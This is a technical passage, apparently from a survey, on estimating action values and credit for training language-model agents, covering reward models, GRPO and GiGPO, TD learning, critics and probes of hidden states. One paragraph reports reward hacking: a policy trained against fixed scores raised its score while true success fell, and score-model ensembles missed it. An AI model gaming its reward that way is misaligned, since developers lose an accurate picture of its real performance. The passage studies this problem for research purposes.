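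Choudhury used Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters for both the policy and the score. The "best of 16" column gives the results when the agent sampled 16 outputs per turn and took the highest-scoring one.

| Policy | Success | Best of 16 | Score used for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$, before the first iteration | 64.9% | 67.9% | Fitted to $\pi_0$ |
| $\pi_1$ | 73.9% | 84.3% | Fitted to $\pi_0$ |
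| $\pi_2$ | 85.8% | 88.8% | Fitted to $\pi_1$ |
| $\pi_3$ | 88.1% | 91.0% | Fitted to $\pi_2$ |

The first two iterations added 9 and 12 points. The last added three successes out of 134 games, which could be chance. Success levelled off within each iteration and rose again after Choudhury refitted the scores. This fits the idea that stale values were limiting the policy, but each new iteration also brought new data and more training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of refitting.

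The best-of-16 results show that values estimated for a slightly older policy can still be very useful. The scores fitted to $\pi_0$ raised $\pi_1$'s success by 10 points, more than they raised $\pi_0$'s. Choosing well among 16 outputs requires only that the scores rank them correctly, and the ranking can stay correct when a change of policy makes the scores wrong. The column also shows that adding a selection rule to fixed weights produces a different policy, with different values.

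Training for too long against fixed scores lowered the success rate. In a run whose score model had learned from 10,000 attempts, success fell from 82 to 70 percent after about 400 training steps, while the average score on held-out data kept rising. Choudhury calls this reward hacking. Training several score models on different parts of the data didn't expose the problem, because all their scores rose. Choudhury leaves open how to detect it without measuring success directly.

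Staleness alone probably doesn't explain this fall. If the scores had been the exact action values of the old policy, a new policy that raised them in every state would have been at least as good as the old one. The more likely cause is error in the fitted scores, which grows as the policy moves towards outputs that the score model has rarely seen. (Training raised the average score, not the score in every state, so the theorem doesn't settle the matter.)

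Optimisation also selects for such errors. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) explains why using the solution to the penalised problem, in which an output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$. Suppose two commands start out equally likely. The first has a true value and a score of 0.5, while the second has a true value of 0.4 but a score of 0.8. With $\beta = 0.1$, the second becomes $e^3 \approx 20$ times as likely as the first. The average score rises from 0.65 to 0.79, while the average true value falls from 0.45 to 0.40. A larger $\beta$ would limit the damage but also slow genuine improvement.

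For this reason *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends judging a score model by the policy trained with it, as well as by its accuracy on a fixed set of examples. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) updates the score model continuously on the policy's recent attempts. A good policy mostly succeeds on easy tasks, so these attempts include few failures for training the score model. The paper therefore gives more weight to whichever outcome is rarer for the task.

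The choice of states also affects the success rate. In another of Choudhury's experiments, half of the states used to update the policy came from an expert's attempts. The starting policy and the scores were unchanged, but the success rate peaked at 82 percent instead of 74. This may be because, by the performance difference lemma, the gain depends on the advantages in states that the new policy will visit, and a policy that succeeds more often will reach states that the old one rarely did.

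### Values under a different policy

A developer can also evaluate an action by how well some other policy would finish the task after it. The table shows how this affects the values of the original coding agent's two choices in $s_0$. "Best of four" means that the agent gets four attempts to finish the task from the resulting state, and a perfect checker picks a successful attempt if there is one.

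| Who continues | Read | Patch | What the value measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 0.894 | 0.553 | This agent's chance of success |
| Best of four attempts by the agent | 0.9999 | 0.960 | The chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds |
| An optimal policy | 1 | 1 | Whether the task can still be saved |

The value $Q^*(s,a)$ under the optimal policy is useful for finding irreversible mistakes. If $Q^*$ falls from 1 to 0 after a command, no agent could have recovered. However, $Q^*$ is a poor forecast of how a weaker agent will do, and it is the same for any actions after which an optimal agent would be equally likely to succeed.

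Nobody can compute $Q^*$ for a realistic task, but *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* derives a related quantity from two versions of a model, one from before reinforcement learning ($\pi_{\text{ref}}$) and one from after it. If the later version is the optimal policy for a reward with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, then

$$\tilde A^*(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\tilde\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

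The result holds even if the environment's responses are random, because the action value already includes the expected value of the next state. If training with $\beta = 0.1$ raised the probability of reading from 0.5 to 0.8, reading has an advantage of 0.047 and patching has an advantage of −0.092.

The assumption that training found the optimum is a strong one. The paper extends its argument to algorithms that clip each update instead of using a penalty, by showing that clipping keeps the two policies close. But a policy can be close to the reference without being the best policy at that distance. The tilde marks the advantage as belonging to the penalised problem, so it includes the penalty for departing from the reference and isn't a difference in the chance of success. In several agent benchmarks, the scores helped to choose the best of eight attempts. That is good evidence that they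 carry information about success, though the method of combining token scores was chosen separately for each application.

**A prover policy.** Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, proposed a policy between these extremes for training models on mathematics. They reward each step by its advantage under a separate "prover" policy $\mu$, in addition to the final reward, so the effective reward for a step is

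$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha\, A^\mu(s,a).$$

Using the model's own advantages as the extra term would add nothing, because training on the final reward already follows them on average. A very weak prover fails after almost every step and a very strong one succeeds after almost every step, so the advantages of both are near zero. In one case, training on a strong prover's action values produced models that only rephrased the question, because the prover could still solve it from the rephrased version.

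Best-of-$K$ policies make the trade-off easy to see. If one attempt succeeds with probability $Q^\pi$, the best of $K$ succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1 - Q^\pi)^K.$$

For the coding agent that keeps reading, the gap in value between patching and reading is 0.20 with one attempt, 0.27 with four and less than 0.001 with 32. The original agent is already fairly reliable, so four attempts shrink its gap from 0.34 to 0.04. A good prover must therefore distinguish between the steps that the model in training takes. Its advantages must also not disagree too much with that model's own, or the two parts of the reward will conflict.

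Experiments support this account. When Setlur and colleagues used the scores to guide a search with a 2-billion-parameter model, a best-of-4 prover did better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. For a 27-billion-parameter model, a 9-billion-parameter prover was more effective than using the 27-billion-parameter model as its own prover. In reinforcement learning, the models soon overtook their provers, yet the fixed scores continued to help. One advantage of a fixed prover is that its values don't change when the trained policy does, although the score model may still become less accurate on new kinds of steps.

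These results come from mathematics, where a step only adds text and the prover can restart from any point. An agent can't undo sending an email, so it can't always try four continuations from the same state. Choudhury tested a similar reward on ALFWorld, using half the action value of the current policy and half the advantage of a reference policy with 65 percent success. Success rose steadily to 82 percent with this reward, but fell from 64 to 32 percent before recovering when the reference was left out. The reference values came from 70,000 attempts and the current policy's from 10,000, so some of the stability may come from the additional data.

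*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a policy that chooses every token with equal probability. The paper proves that always taking the action with the highest value under this random policy is optimal if transitions are deterministic, no two sequences of actions lead to the same state, and the only reward is a fixed amount for a correct ending.

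If a correct ending can still be reached after an action, random choices have some chance of reaching it, so the action's value is positive. Otherwise, its value is zero. In a deterministic environment, an agent that always takes the action with the highest value therefore never enters a branch without a correct ending. In a small example, the agent writes three letters, each from A to D, and four strings are correct, one for each first letter. Every first letter has a value of 1/16. After "A", the correct second letter has a value of 1/4 and the others 0. The correct third letter then has a value of 1.

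The random policy's value measures how many ways of finishing are correct, not how well a skilled agent would do. When transitions are random, acting greedily on these values can pick the wrong action. Suppose one action leads to a state where each of ten commands succeeds half the time. Another leads to a state where one command succeeds 90 percent of the time and the other nine always fail. The random policy's values are 0.5 and 0.09, which favor the first action, but the optimal values are 0.5 and 0.9. The original coding agent chooses at random wherever it has a choice, and acting greedily on its values gives the best policy. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because the agent's patches succeed by chance and reverting returns it to an earlier state.

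ROVER, a training method that He and colleagues built on this idea, averaged 48.4 percent with an 8-billion-parameter model on seven sets of mathematics and science questions, against 41.1 percent for the best competing method. ROVER learns from the current model's own attempts and gives every token in an attempt the same reward. It doesn't estimate random-policy values by running the random policy, because choosing at random among all tokens almost never produces a correct solution. The results are therefore better evidence for the training method than for using random-policy values to choose actions. He and colleagues caution that the conditions may not hold once a model calls tools or receives feedback partway through a task.

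## Estimating values from sampled runs

Solving the Bellman equations for the three-state coding agent took a few lines of algebra because a table listed every state and transition probability. Nobody has such a table for a real agent, but a developer can run the agent, and each run is a sample of what the policy and the environment do together. The methods for estimating values from these samples differ in how many runs they need and what errors they introduce.

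### Monte Carlo estimation

The most direct method follows the definition of the action value. A developer restores state $s$, takes action $a$, lets policy $\pi$ finish the task $n$ times and averages the returns:

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} G^{(i)}.$$

Without the forced action, the same average estimates the state value. *MARGE* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) values partial solutions to maths problems this way, completing each one several times and counting the correct answers. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated experiments, and it doesn't require training a second model.

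If each run ends in a return of 1 or 0 and succeeds with probability $p$, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The WebShop study described in the next section uses 40 continuations. With that number and $p = 0.5$, the standard error is about 0.08, so an estimate of 0.5 is compatible with true values from roughly 0.35 to 0.65.

Comparing two actions is harder than estimating one value because both estimates contain errors. If both values are near 0.5, it takes 800 continuations per action for a difference of 0.05 to equal two standard errors. The choice of action at a typical turn in a long attempt changes the value by no more than that, so forty continuations per action can reveal a serious mistake but can't rank ordinary actions.

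The number of turns the agent must produce grows quickly with the length of the task. Suppose a developer wants 16 continuations after every turn of a 30-turn attempt, and each continuation has as many turns as remained in the original attempt. The agent has to produce $16 \times (29 + 28 + \cdots + 1) = 6{,}960$ further turns. In *ProAct*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured 3 to 6 seconds per turn for a model with 4 billion parameters. At that speed, estimating the values for one attempt would take about 6 to 12 hours if the continuations ran one after another.

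### Restoring a state

Running the policy repeatedly from the same point requires a copy of everything that affects what happens next. For the agent, that includes its context, any notes the harness keeps and the number of turns left. The environment is harder to copy. *DeltaBox* (2026) divides a sandbox's state into its files and the memory of its running processes. The coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands reset a project with the version-control program Git, which recovers the files but loses a running debugger and its history.

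Snapshots of the file system take 10 to 100 milliseconds to create, according to *DeltaBox*, but they also leave out running processes. Snapshots of a virtual machine's memory include the processes and take 0.2 to 2 seconds. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) points out that some tools, such as those for chip design, hold long sessions that are slow to relaunch from saved files, and proposes copying the live session instead.

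A developer can also start from a fresh environment and replay the recorded commands. This needs no special software and no calls to the model, but it works reliably only if the commands give the same results again. If each of 20 commands reproduces its recorded output with probability 0.98, the whole replay matches only 67 percent of the time.

The two methods can also estimate different values. $V^\pi(h)$ averages over all the projects that fit the history, but continuations from a snapshot all use the one project it contains. Replaying the commands in freshly drawn projects, and keeping only the runs whose outputs match the record, samples the projects in the right proportions. The snapshot's value is usually more useful for judging a turn in one fixed project.

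Some of an agent's actions affect systems the developer doesn't control. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, saves the agent's own processes and messages but leaves outside services in their current state. If an agent cancels a flight and the developer then restores an earlier checkpoint, the agent returns to a point before the cancellation, but the airline's database still shows it. *Planarian* (2026) is designed to include remote services in its snapshots, even those with no checkpoint function of their own. But no snapshot can undo a sent email, so Monte Carlo estimation is mostly limited to containers, simulated websites and games.

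### Counting a step as good if any run succeeds

Some methods replace the average with a simpler label: 1 if any of $N$ continuations succeeds and 0 otherwise. *AgentPRM*, by Xi and colleagues, uses this label in its Monte Carlo baseline. If each continuation succeeds with probability $p$, the label is 1 with probability $1 - (1-p)^N$, which is the value under a best-of-$N$ policy.

| True value | Label is 1, N = 8 | Label is 1, N = 16 |
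|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.997 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With eight continuations, an action with a true value of 0.1 gets the label "good" more than half the time, and an action that succeeds three times in ten gets it almost as often as one that succeeds nine times in ten. More continuations make the average more accurate, but they make this label a worse estimate of $Q^\pi$. The label can help find steps after which the task can no longer succeed, but not forecast how a single run will end.

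### Cheaper continuations from a random policy

Yu and colleagues avoid the computation of running the language model by letting a random policy finish the task. In 2048, a puzzle game about merging numbered tiles, a random policy can complete over 1,000 runs in less than 3 seconds. However, the average over these runs estimates the random policy's values instead of the agent's.

The paper tested this critic in 2048 and Sokoban. One version mixed its estimates with those of a learned critic during PPO training. The original model scored higher on all five unseen variants of the games when trained with this mixture than with the learned critic alone. For a model that had already learned from examples to look ahead, the mixture improved results on new Sokoban levels (1.18 boxes placed per level against 0.90) but lowered scores on both variants of 2048.

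More random runs improved training in 2048, as expected, since averaging more runs reduces the standard error. But in Sokoban, 10 runs per state worked better than 100 or 1,000. Yu and colleagues suggest that averaging dilutes the rare successes. This explanation is doubtful, because the expected difference between two actions is the same for any number of runs, and their method rescales the differences anyway. Another possibility is that more runs gave a precise estimate of values under the wrong policy, the random one.

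### Comparing attempts at the same task

GRPO avoids both extra continuations and a critic. The agent makes $N$ attempts at one task, and every action in attempt $i$ receives the same advantage:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_N)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_N)}.$$

If three of eight attempts succeed, every action in a successful attempt gets +1.29 and every action in a failed one gets −0.77. *TAPO* (2026) notes that this signal can't separate the contributions of individual steps.

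The comparison is still informative over many attempts. With $\gamma = 1$, and before we divide by the standard deviation, the average credit for action $a$ in state $s$ approaches $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the start of the task. The true advantage is $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. The table shows the difference for the original coding agent.

| State and action | True advantage | Average credit in GRPO |
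|---|---|---|
| Cause unknown: read | +0.170 | +0.170 |
| Cause unknown: patch | −0.170 | −0.170 |
| Cause known: patch | 0 | +0.213 |
| Wrong patch: revert | +0.362 | 0 |
| Wrong patch: give up | −0.362 | −0.723 |

Within each state, both columns have the same gap between actions. Adding the same amount to every action in a state doesn't change the average gradient. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition that the subtracted baseline must not depend on the sampled response. But the misplaced amounts add noise, which matters more in long attempts.

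Dividing by the standard deviation gives some tasks more weight than others. A success gets an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one in eight attempts, but 1 if four of the eight succeed. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization* warns that this can give very hard or very easy tasks too much influence on training.

Larger groups make the average more accurate, but they leave room for fewer tasks. For a batch of $B$ attempts with $m$ per task and a fixed baseline, Choi and colleagues show that the covariance of the estimated gradient is

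$$\frac{1}{B}\,\Sigma_w + \frac{m}{B}\,\Sigma_b,$$

where $\Sigma_w$ is the variation between attempts at one task and $\Sigma_b$ is the variation between tasks. Raising $m$ therefore never reduces the noise if an equally good baseline is available some other way.

### Comparing steps that share a state

The algorithm in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, GiGPO, adds a comparison between single steps. It searches the $N$ attempts for steps that began in the same environment state, calculates the discounted return $R_t$ from each of them, and subtracts the group's average. The complete advantage is

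$$\hat A_t = \hat A^{\text{attempt}} + \omega\, \frac{R_t - \text{mean}(\text{returns from the same state})}{F},$$

where $\omega$ is 1 in the experiments and $F$ is either the standard deviation or 1.

For example, suppose an agent on a shop's results page opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right item and buys it. In another attempt, the agent goes from the same results page to the next page of results and never finds the product. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the returns from the first results page are $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$ for opening the wrong item, 0.95 for opening the right item and 0 for going to the next page. Subtracting their average of 0.60 gives +0.25, +0.35 and −0.60.

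The right item ranks above the wrong one only because of discounting. With $\gamma = 1$, both would have a return of 1. The wrong item also gets positive credit, which is reasonable if the agent usually recovers from opening it, but one successful attempt isn't enough to show that.

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs, for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The GiGPO figures are from the version with $F = 1$.

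| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a critic | 54.4 | 80.4 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.1 | 90.2 | 67.4 | 75.2 |

The gains over GRPO are large and require little extra computation. Finding the groups and computing the second term took about half a second in a training iteration of about six minutes. Early in the ALFWorld training, many of the matches came from agents going in circles or repeating invalid actions. Over a fifth of the groups at that stage had ten or more steps, and since there were only eight attempts per task, some attempts must have contributed more than one step to the same group.

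GiGPO also needs a rule for deciding when two states are the same. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this rule as a separate function that tests whether two states have the same meaning. Exact text matching would fail if the harness printed the time on every page. A looser rule finds more matches but may introduce the bias shown in the fridge example.

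### Temporal difference learning

A critic can learn from single transitions without waiting for repeated runs from the same state. Let $\hat V$ be its current estimate of the state values. By the Bellman equation, the value of $s_t$ should equal the average of $r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})$. The difference on one observed transition is the temporal difference error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

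Temporal difference learning moves $\hat V(s_t)$ a little in the direction of the error $\delta_t$. If $\hat V$ is exact, the average of $\delta_t$ after action $a$ in state $s$ is $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, so $\delta_t$ is an unbiased estimate of the advantage.

If $\hat V$ is wrong, the estimate inherits the mistake. A developer can rely less on the critic by adding several errors in a row. The intermediate values cancel, which leaves

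$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = \sum_{l=0}^{k-1} \gamma^l \delta_{t+l} = r_t + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k \hat V(s_{t+k}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

Generalised advantage estimation averages these estimates over all $k$, with weights $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$ for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The error $\delta_{t+l}$ appears in every estimate with $k > l$, and the weights of those estimates add up to $\lambda^l$. The average is therefore

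$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ only the next error counts. At $\lambda = 1$ the sum is the actual return minus $\hat V(s_t)$.

Suppose the coding agent reads and finds the cause, applies a wrong patch, reverts it, and then succeeds with a blind patch. With exact values and $\gamma = 1$, the errors for these four steps are +0.213, −0.574, +0.362 and +0.277.

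| Turn | True advantage | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | +0.170 | +0.213 | +0.231 | +0.277 |
| Patch, cause known | 0 | −0.574 | +0.019 | +0.064 |
| Revert | +0.362 | +0.362 | +0.624 | +0.638 |
| Patch, cause unknown | −0.170 | +0.277 | +0.277 | +0.277 |

The last patch was a bad choice that happened to work, but we can't tell this from a single attempt at any setting of $\lambda$. Over many attempts, the estimates in all three columns would average out to the true advantages because the critic is exact.

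Suppose the critic gives the state with a known cause a value of 0.6 instead of 0.936. With $\lambda = 0$, reading gets an average advantage of about −0.10, so training would discourage the better action. With $\lambda = 1$, the average is still +0.170, because the wrong value cancels out. With $\lambda = 0.95$, it is about +0.15.

A high $\lambda$ therefore reduces bias but adds variance from chance events in later turns. In an attempt of 100 turns, a very good critic could reduce the variance of the estimate about a hundredfold, because the squared changes in the success probability add up, on average, to the variance of the outcome. A poor critic produces estimates that have low variance but are biased.

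The effect of $\lambda$ also depends on whether an action is a turn or a token. With $\lambda = 0.95$ per turn, a reward 50 turns away keeps about 8 percent of its direct weight. With the same $\lambda$ per token, a reward 500 tokens away keeps almost none, so estimates for early tokens depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions.

The critic is usually a second language model that outputs a predicted value. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that one pass over a text predicts the value at every position, but training also requires a backward pass for each sequence. Choi and colleagues estimate that such a critic roughly doubles the memory and the computation needed for optimisation.

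### AgentPRM with temporal differences

Xi and colleagues' AgentPRM, which is separate from Choudhury's method of the same name, trains a process reward model $M(s,a)$ on sampled attempts. Its loss has two parts:

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(M(s_t,a_t) - \hat Q_t\big)^2\Big],$$

$$L_A = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big((M(s_t,a_t) - M(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})) - (\hat Q_t - \hat Q_{t-1})\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\hat Q_t$ is the target for turn $t$, and the total loss is $L_Q + \beta L_A$, with $\beta = 1$. The second part is meant to teach the model each turn's advantage. An advantage normally requires a state value as well, but Xi and colleagues assume deterministic transitions and no reward before the end. With $\gamma = 1$, the value of an action then equals the value of the one state it can lead to, so

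$$V(s_t) = Q(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad A(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

Gao, Lin and colleagues use the same identity for maths solutions, where it is safe because a reasoning step only adds text.

The targets come from generalised advantage estimation with $\lambda = 0.95$, and the same substitution gives the temporal difference error

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma M(s_t,a_t) - M(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

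The target $\hat Q_t$ is the weighted sum of these errors plus $M(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$. At the last turn, the target is simply the final reward.

Xi and colleagues tested the model with beam search. At each turn of the widest search, the agent samples eight next actions for each of eight partial attempts and keeps the eight resulting attempts with the highest scores. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B. Results for WebShop and TextCraft (a crafting game) are success rates, and those for BabyAI (a grid world with written instructions) are average rewards times 100.

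| Scoring model | WebShop, 2×2 | WebShop, 4×4 | WebShop, 8×8 | BabyAI, 8×8 | TextCraft, 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome only | 51.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Value model without the advantage term | 50.5 | 59.0 | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 61.0 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

On WebShop, AgentPRM kept improving as the search widened, while the value model fell back to 54.5, which was 21.5 points lower. That gap is too large to be noise, even with only 100 test tasks. But the value model was also different in that its label for each step was the final reward of the attempt, so the advantage term may not explain the whole gap. In a separate test, removing only that term lowered performance under every sampling method, which is better evidence that it helps. AgentPRM's lead on WebShop was only 5 points with a model of half a billion parameters.

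AgentPRM also did better than Monte Carlo labels, scoring 76.0 against 70.5 on WebShop, although the Monte Carlo method used 1.9 times as many sampled tokens. This comparison may understate how well Monte Carlo estimation works in general, because the method used here labeled a step as good if any of 16 continuations succeeded. A step with a true value of 0.1 would usually have been labeled good. Averaging the outcomes of the same 16 continuations would have required no extra sampling.

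The substitution fails when transitions are random. In the earlier example of the unreliable service, running the test has a value of 0.75, but a timeout leads to a state with a value of only 0.4. Suppose the agent chooses a retry with a value of 0.5. The retry's true advantage is $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$, but the substitution gives $0.5 - 0.75 = -0.25$, which wrongly attributes the drop in value from the timeout to the retry. The same problem arises in a deterministic environment whenever a tool reveals something new.

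With random transitions, the fitted action values can still be correct. At $\gamma = 1$, the previous turn's prediction cancels out of the target, and the remaining errors average to zero when $M$ is exact. However, the difference between two scores can no longer be read as the credit for a turn. Intermediate rewards also break the identity, because then $Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}) = r_{t-1} + \gamma V(s_t)$. The first turn has no earlier action from which to get a state value.

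### How accurate are learned critics?

A low training loss doesn't show that a critic can distinguish good states from bad ones. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) checked this directly for reasoning tasks. They collected partial solutions, completed each 20 times to get a reference value, and measured the average absolute error of several estimators against that value.

PPO's critic predicted little more than the average success rate for each problem. On unseen maths problems, its error was 0.161, compared with 0.164 for GRPO's group average, which assigns the same value to every step. After training on the same problems, the critic's error was still 0.152.

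Chen and colleagues' alternative, Hista, needs no critic. It represents each partial solution by the language model's hidden states, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. To estimate the value of a partial solution, Hista finds the most similar partial solutions in other attempts at the same problem and averages those attempts' final rewards, giving closer matches more weight. A simpler method, Numca, groups partial solutions by the numbers that appear in them. The table gives the average errors for a 3-billion-parameter model.

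| Estimator | Maths | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group average | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.157 |
| PPO critic, trained on the same problems | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.144 |
| Numca | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.154 |
| Hista | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.119 |
| One continuation per state | 0.235 | 0.272 | 0.162 |
| Two continuations per state | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.113 |
| Three continuations per state | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.083 |

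Hista is about as accurate as running two continuations from every state, but it doesn't need those runs. The reference values are themselves imprecise, with a standard error of 0.11 when the true value is 0.5, so even a perfect estimator would have a measured error above zero. Better value estimates improved training only modestly. When Chen and colleagues added Hista to DAPO, a variant of GRPO, average maths scores for five Qwen2.5 models rose by 0.5 to 1.6 points.

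These are single-reply tasks. Values may be easier to estimate in agent tasks, because a tool's output can visibly change the chance of success. In the household experiment with copied environments, for instance, using the critic to choose between actions raised the success rate. A critic that predicted only the average for each task could not have done this.

Choi and colleagues also use hidden states, but they take them from the model being trained. Their method, POISE, fits a linear formula that predicts the expected reward for a prompt from the hidden states near the end of the prompt and of the reasoning, and from measures of how uncertain the model was about its tokens. The prediction serves as the baseline. This adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the formula's inputs.

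A baseline that depends on the response it evaluates can distort training. If it predicted each response's reward perfectly, every advantage would be zero. POISE therefore samples two responses per prompt and uses the hidden states of each to predict the baseline for the other. Without this exchange, the average score on seven maths benchmarks fell from 50.1 to 40.7 percent. PPO with a full-size critic scored 49.3 percent. In a test over six subjects, POISE beat DAPO by 1.35 points with one model and 1.96 with another. POISE gives only one value per prompt, and Choi and colleagues leave turn-by-turn tracking of an agent's value to future work.

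### Critics that give values in words

An agent can learn from a number that an action was poor, but not how to improve it. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a critic that predicts in words what will happen after an action and then writes an assessment of the action. The same language model acts as agent and critic, with different prompts.

The critic learns from single transitions, as in temporal difference learning. After each observed step, the model predicts, in text, what will follow from the new state. It combines this prediction with a description of the observed step, and the combined text becomes the target for the prediction from the earlier state. To improve the policy, the model rewrites its proposed action using the critic's assessment and learns to produce the rewritten version directly.

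Hong and colleagues measured the accuracy of the assessments on tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They had another language model turn each assessment into a probability of success, then calculated the fraction of the variation in actual returns that these probabilities explained. A constant prediction would score 0. Even exact values would usually score below 1, because outcomes depend partly on chance.

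| Critic | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| In words, before training | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| In words, after training | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Numerical, Monte Carlo targets | 0.41 | 0.28 |

Training nearly doubled the verbal critic's score, including on airline tasks not in its training data, but the numerical critic was still more accurate. Each score comes from only 100 attempts.

The verbal critic was nevertheless more useful for training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with it solved 42 percent of the retail tasks, against 31 percent with PPO and 32 percent with GRPO. A 32-billion-parameter model solved 56 percent with the verbal critic, 52 percent with PPO and 49 percent with GRPO. When the smaller model used verbal assessments only to pick the best of several sampled actions, it solved 29 percent, so most of its gain seems to come from rewriting actions, not from more accurate values.

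## Whether agents act on the values they encode

A language model's hidden states can contain the information needed to rank its options even when it chooses badly. POISE, for example, predicts rewards from the hidden states of a model not trained as a critic. This doesn't show whether the model uses such information when it acts. To test this, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, estimated the values of an agent's possible actions, tried to read those values from its hidden states, and checked which action it took.

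### Reading values with a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something from a network's hidden states. For a hidden-state vector $h$, the probe computes

$$\hat v = w^\top h + b.$$

Training adjusts only the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$, not the language model. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the information is present in an easily extracted form. Researchers keep the probe simple because a more powerful one could compute the answer itself rather than extract it.

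Luo and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B in two environments. In the first, the agent has 24 steps to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid with hidden obstacles. It sees only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt lists every cell it has seen so far. Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal on 13 percent of maps, and in 81 percent of its attempts it went back and forth between the same positions at least once. The other two models reached it on 55 to 58 percent of maps.

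The value of a move in the grid is the negative of the remaining distance,

$$V(s,a) = -d(s_a, g),$$

where $s_a$ is the cell the move leads to, $g$ is the goal, and $d$ is the length of the shortest path if every unseen cell is free. Suppose the goal is three cells above the agent and an obstacle lies directly above it. Moving left or right leaves four more steps, while moving down leaves six. The probe was compared with a baseline that measures distance as if there were no obstacles, which would send the agent up into the obstacle.

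The second environment was WebShop, where the final reward ranges from 0 to 1 depending on how well the purchase matches the instruction. At pages where the model's top choice was to click on a product, Luo and colleagues sampled 48 actions, then kept the top choice and up to two common alternatives. They estimated $Q^\pi(s,a)$ for each click from 40 continuations by the same model. The probe used the hidden states at the products' identifiers in the prompt to predict which of two products had the higher value. The baseline ranked products by how closely their wording matched the instruction.

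In both environments, the hidden states came from the prompt, before the model wrote anything. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which the probe and the policy picked the better action.

| Environment | Model | Both right | Only the probe right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6 | 58.3 | 0.3 |
| Grid | GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2 | 37.5 | 0.2 |
| Grid | Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0 | 34.2 | 1.6 |
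| WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4 | 43.9 | 7.4 |
| WebShop | GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5 | 39.8 | 5.0 |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4 | 39.8 | 10.3 |

Only the policy was right in the remaining decisions, which made up 0.1 to 1.8 percent of grid states and 8.3 to 12.7 percent of WebShop states. Luo and colleagues call the gap value-policy dissociation.

The imbalance is less informative than it looks. In the grid, the probe was right at least 97.9 percent of the time, so the share of cases where only the probe was right is almost the same as the policy's error rate. Replacing the probe with an ordinary path-finding program would produce the same pattern, and nobody would conclude that the language model had ignored the program's output. The result is interesting only if the model itself computed what the probe reads.

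### Steering the agent by value

Probes show only correlations, so Luo and colleagues also edited the hidden states while the model ran. If the policy depends on the direction $w$ that the probe reads, pushing the hidden state along $w$ should make the higher-valued action more likely.

They compared this with a method they call Natural Value Transport (NVT). A probe predicts values from hidden states, while NVT predicts how hidden states change when values change. It fits a matrix $B$ by minimising

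$$\sum_i w_i \,\|\Delta h_i - B\,\Delta v_i\|^2 + \lambda \|B\|^2,$$

where $\Delta v_i$ is a difference in value, $\Delta h_i$ is the matching difference in hidden states, $w_i$ is the weight of each comparison, and $\lambda$ keeps the matrix small. To raise the value of an action by $\delta v$, the method adds $B\,\delta v$ to the hidden state. In the grid, the differences came from pairs of prompts that were identical except that one cell was blocked or free. In WebShop, they came from two products on the same page.

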